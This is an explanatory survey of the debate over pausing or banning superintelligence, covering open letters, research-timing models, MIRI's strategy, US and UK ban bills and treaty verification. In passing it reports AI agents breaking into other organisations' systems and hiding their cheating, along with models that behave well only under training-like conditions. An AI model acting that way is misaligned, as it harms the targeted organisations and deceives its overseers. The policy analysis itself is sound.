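| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Signed | Signed |
| Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | Signed | Did not sign |
| Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple | Signed | Did not sign |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Did not sign (false name removed) | Signed |
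| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Did not sign | Signed |
| Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | Did not sign | Signed |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | Did not sign (false name removed) | Did not sign |

According to Meyer, Hinton did not sign FLI's letter in March because he did not want to criticise any company while he still worked for Google. He had left by the time CAIS published its statement. His absence from the letter therefore does not show that he was less worried than the people who signed it. Other employees of AI companies may have kept quiet for similar reasons, so a list of signatories would understate concern inside the industry if they did.

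Altman said he didn't sign FLI's letter because it missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". But he did sign the 22-word statement on extinction, which, as Meyer pointed out, has no technical nuance either. The pause itself seems more likely to have been the obstacle. He could agree that AI might cause extinction and keep building it, whereas signing FLI's letter would have put him under pressure to stop.

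Google DeepMind was similarly divided. Three of its researchers were among the letter's prominent signatories, while Hassabis signed only the statement. A researcher can call for a pause as an individual, but people would have taken the chief executive's signature as a promise on the company's behalf.

The two statements therefore attracted people with different views. Many who signed only the letter wanted companies to slow down for reasons other than extinction, such as misinformation or jobs. The heads of the leading developers accepted that AI might cause extinction but did not join the call for a pause. To persuade them, campaigners would have to show that slowing down would make AI safer, and that a company could do it without letting a less careful rival take the lead.

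## The case for slowing AI to give research more time

Slowing AI development might make AI safer by giving researchers more time to learn how to control it. On this view, advocating a slowdown supports research, much as a grant does. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez made this argument in November 2022, four months before the pause letter, in a post titled *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. Until a few months earlier, they had encouraged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment.

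Larsen and colleagues changed their minds mainly because a researcher who works on alignment for a year adds one person's work, while someone who delays AGI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year. The best researchers may also be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher could contribute more by giving them extra time. Larsen and colleagues estimated that 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment, and they wanted 50% to do so and the other half to work on delaying AGI. They assumed that AGI was probably 5 to 15 years away and that current safety methods would probably fail. Anyone who rejects either assumption has less reason to agree.

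They wanted meetings between safety researchers and AI companies, experiments that showed theoretical dangers in real systems, and tests that might persuade a company to delay a dangerous model. They proposed little lobbying and admitted that they knew little about working with governments. At first, "buying time" meant persuading developers, and some of that work was itself research.

A month later Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction had spent some fifteen years on very ambitious technical plans while dismissing a slowdown as too difficult. Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. She thought a delay of even a year or two could matter a lot, because relations between countries might improve or public opinion might shift and allow a longer delay. She also doubted that economic pressure makes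 technologies inevitable. Concern about safety or ethics has greatly slowed nuclear energy and human cloning, for example. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that governments can hold back a valuable technology, and how much harm that can do.

Nick Bostrom, who received FLI's largest grant in 2015, made a related argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He conjectured that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology could provide. If so, they are unlikely to avoid a dangerous technology for ever, but they can still influence which technologies come first. They can do this by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which Bostrom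 called differential technological development. A pause on frontier models fits this approach only if it slows safety research less than it slows model development.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety researchers start out producing 100 units of useful work a year, that this rate grows steadily by 30% a year, and that people need 1,000 units before they can build superintelligence safely. After T years the researchers have produced 100 × (1.3^T − 1) / ln 1.3 units. If superintelligence arrives in four years, they will have only about 707 units, but a one-year delay would bring the total to about 1,034, which is enough. To reach that total in four years, they would have to work at a rate about 46% higher throughout.

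The extra year adds so much because it comes when the field is largest. But if 70% of useful work needs more advanced models, and a pause prevents anyone from building them, the extra year adds only about 98 units, for a total of about 805. Reaching 1,000 would then take a pause of almost two and a half years, even if the field kept growing.

Real research may not add up this way. A single missing idea could make the other 999 units useless, and if the problem has no solution, no delay would be long enough. Still, the value of a pause depends heavily on what researchers can do during it, and therefore on when it happens.

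Larsen and colleagues thought the final year would be the most valuable, because there would be more researchers by then, and they would understand the problem better and know which kind of system they had to make safe. They might also have AI assistants, which could make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable as one in 2022. In the example, a final year worth five times the first would add about 570 units and bring the total to almost 1,280. This depends on whether AI systems can do safety research that people can trust.

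*Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that people may gain nothing by starting a project now if a coming technology will make it much faster and nobody needs the results before then. Safety researchers can't wait in this way if the technology that would speed up their work is also the one they need to make safe.

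A late pause is therefore better for research, provided that researchers can use the most advanced models while developers neither release nor improve them. But someone must recognise the right moment, and a developer must be willing to stop when it has the most to gain by continuing. People who doubt that this will happen may reasonably prefer an earlier pause, even though it would help research less.

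### The cost of moving researchers

Moving researchers from alignment to buying time reduces the amount of alignment research done. If the share of researchers working on alignment fell from 80% to 50%, the field would lose three-eighths of its people. If all researchers were equally productive, those remaining in the example would produce about 646 units of research in five years, fewer than the full group would have produced in four. The researchers who moved would have to delay AI by about fifteen months just to make up the loss.

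Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez would reply that researchers differ greatly in productivity, and that those with promising ideas should stay where they are. They roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would be worth 1.5 to 5 hours of research, though they were already revising the figure. They also admitted that it is very hard to tell which junior researchers will be exceptional, so some of the people who switched from research might have been the ones the field most needed.

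A reader called Linch raised a different problem when Akash Wasil posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Linch argued that, with perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to make AI more capable, an average person would make about a hundred times less difference by trying to slow the large group than by joining the small one. This is a good warning against assuming that slowing AI takes little effort. But the 30,000 do not each decide how fast to go. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence.

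Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, the forum where the post first appeared, thought the world would get much worse if many people followed the post's advice, although buying time was among the best uses he could see for his own time. He wrote that people who heard how powerful AGI would be mostly became keener to help build it. He also worried that a group organised around politics would be tempted to exaggerate or lie, and would lose the honest judgement that research needs. Anthropic's history gives the first worry some support, since its founders' concern about safety led them to start another frontier AI company.

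### Losing the lead

A delay can backfire if it affects only careful developers. Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful rivals. If only those companies stopped for a year, they could lose their whole lead. Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time. The group accepted the risk because they thought the main danger was that nobody would find a solution, and without one it matters less who builds AGI.

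In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building weapons, whatever the other does. Grace argued that AI may be different because the weapon might kill its owner. In her simple model, two players each have 10 units to lose. Building AI costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if either player builds, AI might destroy everything both have. The table gives a player's average result when the chance of this is 50%.

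| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

With Grace's payoffs, building is better whatever the other player does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and holding back is better whatever the other does if it is above 90%. Between those thresholds, each player should do what the other does. Both do best if both hold back, but neither should hold back without good reason to believe the other will, which is an argument for an agreement with inspections and against stopping alone. Grace made up the payoffs, and the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the price of building AI, so the real thresholds could be very different.

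Grace also modelled players who divide their effort between safety and speed. In one of her cases, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and half the benefit of a player's safety work passes to the rival. The player has a 50% chance of winning the race if it puts no effort into safety, and no chance if it puts all its effort there. It should still put all its effort into safety, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning. This result holds only if the rival uses the research. Grace (2023) added in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, an article for the general public, that the winner of the race might be the AI itself.

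### Overhang and the 2023 pause debate

In September 2023, as the pause letter's six-month period ended, supporters and opponents of a pause debated it on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. They partly agreed that governments would have to ban frontier models, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, while allowing or separately regulating smaller ones.

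The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She wrote that researchers make AI safe by trying something, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause, she argued, would leave them with models no more powerful than GPT-4, which they could already align fairly well. She compared this to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and, in her view, produced theories that were at best of little use. In the worked example, she would put the share of research that needs better models very high.

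The history is a good reason for caution, but researchers during a 2023 pause would have had GPT-4, which their predecessors did not. By 2026 they had much more capable models, so a pause then would have hindered their work less than one in 2023, at least on problems that already appear in those models.

Belrose also warned of an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or ideas that builds up during a pause and could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such jumps, because people would have too little time to notice and correct mistakes. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power of graphics chips per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. Most pause proposals did not restrict chip research, so developers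 could train much larger models as soon as a pause ended.

At the same rate, however, computing power per dollar would grow by only about 15% in six months and 32% in a year. Based on hardware improvement alone, Belrose's argument is much stronger against a ten-year pause than against the one FLI requested, though companies could also stockpile chips or save up ideas. A government could reduce the jump by slowing chip development too or by lifting the pause gradually, but Belrose expected politics to prevent both. Bostrom had argued in 2014 that people probably shouldn't celebrate faster computers, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to his book.

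Her third objection was that a realistic pause would not be international. Research would move to countries with weaker rules or to illegal laboratories, taking the least cautious researchers with it. As those countries caught up, governments would come under pressure to end the pause quickly, making a sudden jump more likely. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also wanted to avoid a pause in only a few countries. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) supported a pause on large training runs through an agreement centred on countries and international companies, and agreed with David Manheim, another participant, that "We absolutely cannot delay responding".

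Belrose considered such an agreement highly unlikely. When a critic described a pause as a stop-gap until stronger international rules were ready, she replied that nobody could assume those rules would follow, and asked whether the stop-gap would be worse than nothing if they did not. Even if governments had agreed on a global pause and made it work, she would have opposed it, because she feared that the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

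Belrose and her critics also disagreed about how much safety research was needed. She argued that developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, unlike a brain, and that training would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to harm people. If she was right, people might need far fewer than 1,000 units of research and could complete them without a delay. A reader replied that researchers could not yet distinguish a model that would behave well everywhere from one that had learned to behave well only in conditions like its training. Belrose also thought that supporters of a pause had to prove their case, since governments do not pause most new technologies. A reader of her essay on LessWrong answered that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, and thought the main question was whether other countries would join a pause.

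### Bostrom on how long to wait

Delay also harms anyone who dies before superintelligence could have helped them. About 170,000 people die each day, and a well-designed superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, though he considered only the interests of people alive today.

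Bostrom first supposed that people could expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, roughly how long they would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the choice is to build it now or never, building it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. He then considered more realistic models in which people can wait while safety improves.

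In the simplest of these, let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m₁ the yearly chance after it, and P the current risk that it kills everyone. Waiting is worthwhile as long as P falls each year by more than m₀(1 − P) − m₁. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and P at 20%, that is about 1.9 percentage points a year. So even someone who cares only about living people should want another year of research if they expect it to reduce the risk from 20% to 15%, but not if they expect it to reduce the risk only to 19%.

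Bostrom expected research to reduce the risk fastest just after developers had AGI but before they deployed it widely. Researchers could then test the real system and perhaps use it to help them. He expected a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of slower gains. In many of his scenarios, the best plan was to pause at that point for some months or a few years. In several, it was also best to reach AGI sooner than planned so that this period began earlier, a combination he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

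He also modelled pass-or-fail safety tests that are sometimes wrong. In his model, the best policy was to deploy a system sooner if it kept passing and later if it kept failing, which a fixed-length pause does not allow. This policy works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test. In 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei also asked for an extra year or two for safety work.

Bostrom listed many ways a badly timed or badly designed pause could backfire. An early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to stop when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, and a short moratorium could become permanent. He did not estimate probabilities for most of these outcomes. He also noted that even an unsuccessful call for a pause might bring safety research more money.

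The largest omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. If extinction would also prevent billions of later lives, a much smaller reduction in risk justifies another year's wait. Bostrom showed in 2003 that this view could justify very long delays. In his LessWrong introduction to the paper, he says he had planned to analyse this too but left it for later work that "might never get done". When readers criticised the paper, he replied that he would not defend its focus on living people as the right view all things considered.

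The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, described the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. This is a reasonable description of Bostrom's results for the years before AGI, but it leaves out the pause he recommended afterwards. The leaders of an AI company might also stop waiting before the rest of humanity would want them to. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

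### People who did both

Some of the best-known people who asked for a pause have continued to do technical research. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark co-wrote with others in 2024, proposes giving an AI system a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system's behaviour will satisfy that statement in the model. The proposal develops the verification research in the agenda that accompanied FLI's 2015 letter. A proof of this kind still shows that a system is safe only if the model is accurate and the statement correctly describes which effects are acceptable.

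Bengio has also warned governments and the public about AI many times. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, with money from FLI and other donors. Its researchers are trying to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could estimate the chance that an AI agent's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. A delay would give LawZero longer to build this before companies release more capable agents.

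Tegmark became one of the movement's most prominent campaigners but kept his research group at MIT. In 2023, the year of the pause letter, he and Wes Gurnee found that language models internally represent where places are and when events happened. Such work may eventually help people check what a model is doing.

Bengio and Tegmark are good evidence that a person can campaign for a slowdown without abandoning research, but weaker evidence about the movement as a whole. A famous professor with students and donors can do both more easily than a junior researcher who has to choose one job. Larsen and his co-authors wanted many researchers to leave technical work, though they wanted half to remain.

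The argument for buying time depends on research. In the worked example, five years without researchers produce nothing, just as four years do. Someone who makes this argument must think that research can succeed but needs longer. A person can also want a delay because they hope relations between countries will improve, as Grace did, or because they have given up on making superintelligence safe. Support for a pause therefore reveals little about a person's confidence in research unless they explain what they want the time for.

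## The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Some people who want a delay think nobody can say how long it should last. The pause that FLI requested in March 2023 would have ended after six months, and anyone who still objected would then have had to explain why the next model was dangerous. A prohibition would have no fixed end date, so developers would have to show that superintelligence was safe before building it.

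Supporters of a prohibition argue that developers should have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it, because they might not get a chance to learn from a mistake. When an aircraft crashes, engineers study the wreckage and improve the design. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to improve anything, so its developers would have to succeed at the first attempt. Researchers have no generally accepted method for doing so. Without one, nobody can say how long the remaining work will take, or know whether a prohibition with a fixed end date would last long enough.

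In the earlier example of an invented research field whose output grows by 30% a year, researchers would finish 1,000 units of research in just under five years and 5,000 in about ten. If superintelligence were four years away, a one-year pause would be long enough if safety took 1,000 units, but would end about five years too soon if it took 5,000. A government that doesn't know how much research safety requires cannot choose the right length for a pause, but it can keep the pause in place until superintelligence is shown to be safe.

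### Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he said that he respected the people who had signed FLI's letter and that a six-month pause was better than nothing. But AI researchers had taken more than 60 years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, if only in the sense of not killing everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. With a superhuman system, he wrote, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead".

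The Effective Altruism Forum's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's full proposal. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of chips, track every chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the limit as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted participating governments to be willing to destroy it in an air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

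One reader on the forum replied that the proposal made sense for Yudkowsky, who apparently thought doom more than 99% likely, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%. The case for the proposal depends heavily on how likely extinction is, though milder prohibitions require less certainty. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might reject the air strikes and still want developers to show first that their systems are safe.

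MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. It turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky decided that greater intelligence would not guarantee greater morality. By December 2020 its leaders thought their latest research programme had "largely failed", and in 2023 MIRI changed its strategy to put policy and public communication ahead of research (MIRI, 2024). Its staff thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction, and the public and policymakers had responded to warnings better than the staff expected. They thought a policy campaign was also very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan they knew of.

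MIRI's change of priorities is the movement's clearest case of lost confidence in research, though the institute did not give research up. Its staff were pessimistic that alignment research would succeed unless governments gave it more time, so their case was still partly one for delay. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had led the institute, went further and thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, but should first find ways to enhance it. One colleague disagreed with the whole change of priorities and argued that MIRI would contribute more through research, including work on safety standards. A reader also objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, too small a sample to conclude that the problem is close to hopeless.

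By the end of the year, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and so neither choose nor understand the goals a system ends up with. A superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would have little reason to keep people alive and would be able to kill them. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but conditions in space differ from those in the tests, and nobody can retrieve it for repairs.

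### The 2025 statement and the Pro-Human Declaration

On 22 October 2025 FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there was broad scientific consensus that it would be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and five Nobel laureates among the first to sign. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed.

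The public buy-in condition means that even if every scientist agreed that a particular design was safe, governments would keep the ban until the public accepted it. FLI's Anthony Aguirre complained that no developer had asked humanity whether it wanted superintelligence. This is an argument from consent, and a person can accept it without believing that extinction is likely.

Max Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government intervened, rather than ask developers to stop voluntarily, as FLI had in 2023.

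FLI then looked for allies well outside AI research. In January 2026 it gathered a coalition in New Orleans to agree on a longer text, which it published on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). Most of the declaration's 33 principles concern matters other than a ban on superintelligence, such as children's use of chatbots, monopolies, privacy and companies' legal liability.

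One of the Declaration's principles repeats the 2025 signatories' call for a prohibition, but requires a consensus that superintelligence "can be done" safely rather than that it "will be done" safely. This wording is weaker because a safety method that a hurried company might skip would satisfy it.

Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) agree only with the "spirit" of its principles, so their support is weak evidence that they would vote for a ban. The Declaration's website lists the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, as an endorser. But when two members of Congress published a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, the group's chief executive praised them and called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

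### The bills in Washington and London

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sponsored that bill. Sanders had quoted both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition in the findings of an earlier bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*). On 15 September he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington. Bannon and other Republicans also attended, according to the Associated Press' *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

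Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. They pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, also quoted the companies' commitments, including OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if it could not operate its models safely. Sanders and Casar argued that the companies had done little to keep such promises, and that Congress should therefore make them binding.

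The main provisions, from the summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and from Roll Call's report, are:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
- a ban on systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions;
- a pause on advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules;
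- a duty on developers to submit plans to the department before development and obtain its approval before release;
- prison sentences of up to 20 years, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- a duty on the US government to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad.

The corporate death penalty would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

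The bill combines a pause with a prohibition that is stricter than FLI's. Sanders and Casar's summary gives no condition for ending the ban on superintelligence, so lifting it would take another act of Congress. The pause on other advanced systems does have a condition for ending, but developers could not meet it until the department wrote its rules.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher, but the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. On 2 December Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the session that begins in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The Democrats did well in the November elections, which may help him in Congress. But President Trump, who told the United Nations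 in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, can still veto the bill.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom, let the government monitor and restrict its precursors, and commit the country to seeking an international ban. ControlAI also advised on the American bill, according to the Turkish outlet Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*. So the similarity of the two bills does not show that legislators in the two countries reached the idea independently.

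Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual legislator without the government's backing. Such bills rarely become law, and this one, scheduled for a second reading on 13 November, was unlikely to go much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government was still considering narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Sobel hoped the bill would make ministers confront the danger, and wanted Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in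 2027.

### What a ban would cover

Critics can fairly object that nobody has settled what superintelligence is. Even the campaigners' own texts differ.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Preamble to FLI's 2025 statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| FLI's press release for the same statement | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks |
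| Sponsors' summary of the US bill | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| US bill, as the Associated Press describes it | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| UK bill | AI that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round human authorities |
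| ControlAI's amendment on an AI "kill switch" | AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability |

The differences could decide which products are legal. A system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks would usually count as AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that some existing frontier models already qualify. The ban on precursors could reach even further, because a ban on systems able to deceive people might cover models that companies already have. The OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but courts would apply the wording Congress passed.

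Sobel's definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), describes the damage a system could do, which avoids the problem of measuring its intelligence. But regulators would need to recognise that a system could do such damage before anyone used it that way. Campaigners reply that this is why both bills cover precursors, which regulators could look for while a system was still weak enough to stop.

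Yudkowsky's limit on computing power is easier to apply because inspectors can count chips and estimate how many calculations they perform. But it would stop some large, harmless systems and miss any dangerous one that needed little computation. Legislators could combine such a limit with tests for precursors. Vague wording is therefore more a reason to rewrite these bills than to reject every prohibition, though it does mean that supporters of a ban may disagree about what to ban.

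### Verifying and enforcing a halt

Even a well-drafted national law would not apply to developers in other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relied on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it does not address the worry that China would continue development.

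In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, argues that an American ban must come with a policy to prevent and deter superintelligence everywhere, beginning with bilateral agreements. He also rejects pacing as an alternative, because he thinks a slower route to superintelligence ends in the same danger.

MIRI's governance researchers drafted a treaty in November 2025 to show how such an agreement could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members do not have to trust each other. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate for GPT-4, and monitor smaller runs down to 10²². Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could check how it was being used. People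 could continue to use existing AI systems.

Simple arithmetic shows how the two limits work together. Suppose an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, which is a reasonable figure. Sixteen of them would need 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds, or about five years, to reach the limit on training. A cheat with an undeclared cluster would have to wait that long or gather more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

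Like the limit in the 2023 letter, this one would weaken as training methods improve. If a new method made each operation ten times as productive, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about six months. The draft would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on hardware, because a researcher can work out an algorithm on a whiteboard, and it would restrict science more directly. The drafters warn that progress in AI could make their plan less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

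Trump showed no support for a treaty prohibiting superintelligence in September, when he called AI a race and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". One advantage of such a treaty over a ban on autonomous weapons is that the handful of countries that make nearly all the advanced chips and frontier models could begin without waiting for the rest of the world. But any one of the largest of these countries could make the treaty useless by staying out.

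Force would not solve this. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007, and that neither strike led to war. Another commenter replied that Israel had nuclear weapons and its targets did not, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. A coalition might be able to threaten a small country that built a secret data centre, but China would have to want the agreement because a coalition could not safely threaten it.

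### Waiting for a scientific consensus

If governments agreed on a ban with FLI's conditions, they might never be able to lift it. FLI did not say who would decide that a consensus existed or how broad it had to be. The most convincing evidence of safety might have to come from systems close to superintelligence, which the ban could prevent anyone from building. MIRI conceded in a footnote to its strategy update that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to move forward. Soares suggested that researchers could instead work on enhancing human intelligence or emulating human brains in computers, because the risks would be much lower and success would be easier to recognise.

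Supporters have reasonable answers to part of this. A broad consensus need not include everyone, and researchers could keep studying every model below the limit. The standard is also close to the one OpenAI set for its Superalignment team, which had to convince the wider research community. If scientists never reached a consensus, supporters could say that people had been right not to build superintelligence.

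Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction. He denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the same text as an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

Russell's description would fit how governments treat medicines. Selling an untested drug is illegal, but few people would say that governments have banned new drugs. A drug company, however, knows which trials it must run and can start with a few volunteers. Nobody has designed an equivalent trial for superintelligence, so Russell's safety requirement would stop the same work as an outright ban unless researchers found a way to meet it.

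Not even MIRI wants a permanent ban. It would consider it an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. Bostrom's calculations of what is lost by waiting also apply to a prohibition, and the losses grow the longer scientists take to agree that superintelligence is safe.

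## The case for developers slowing down together

Congress and Parliament are unlikely to prohibit superintelligence soon, but the companies that build frontier models could slow down without a law. Supporters of this approach want developers to slow down whenever their safeguards fall behind their models, under commitments that rivals and governments can check. Without such checks, a developer that would gladly slow down alongside its rivals may keep racing because it cannot tell what they are doing, as in Katja Grace's model of an AI race.

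### Responsible scaling policies

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, published in 2023, was in effect a promise to pause under certain conditions. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains that the company sorted its models into safety levels, inspired by biosafety standards in American laboratories. A level 2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it could not do this at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

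Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, supported promises of this kind, known as if-then commitments. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), he wrote that research on AI's risks could easily take decades to mature. Like Amodei, he saw dangers in regulating either too early or too late. Companies could instead publish rough commitments at once, then find and fix their flaws, as they do with their products.

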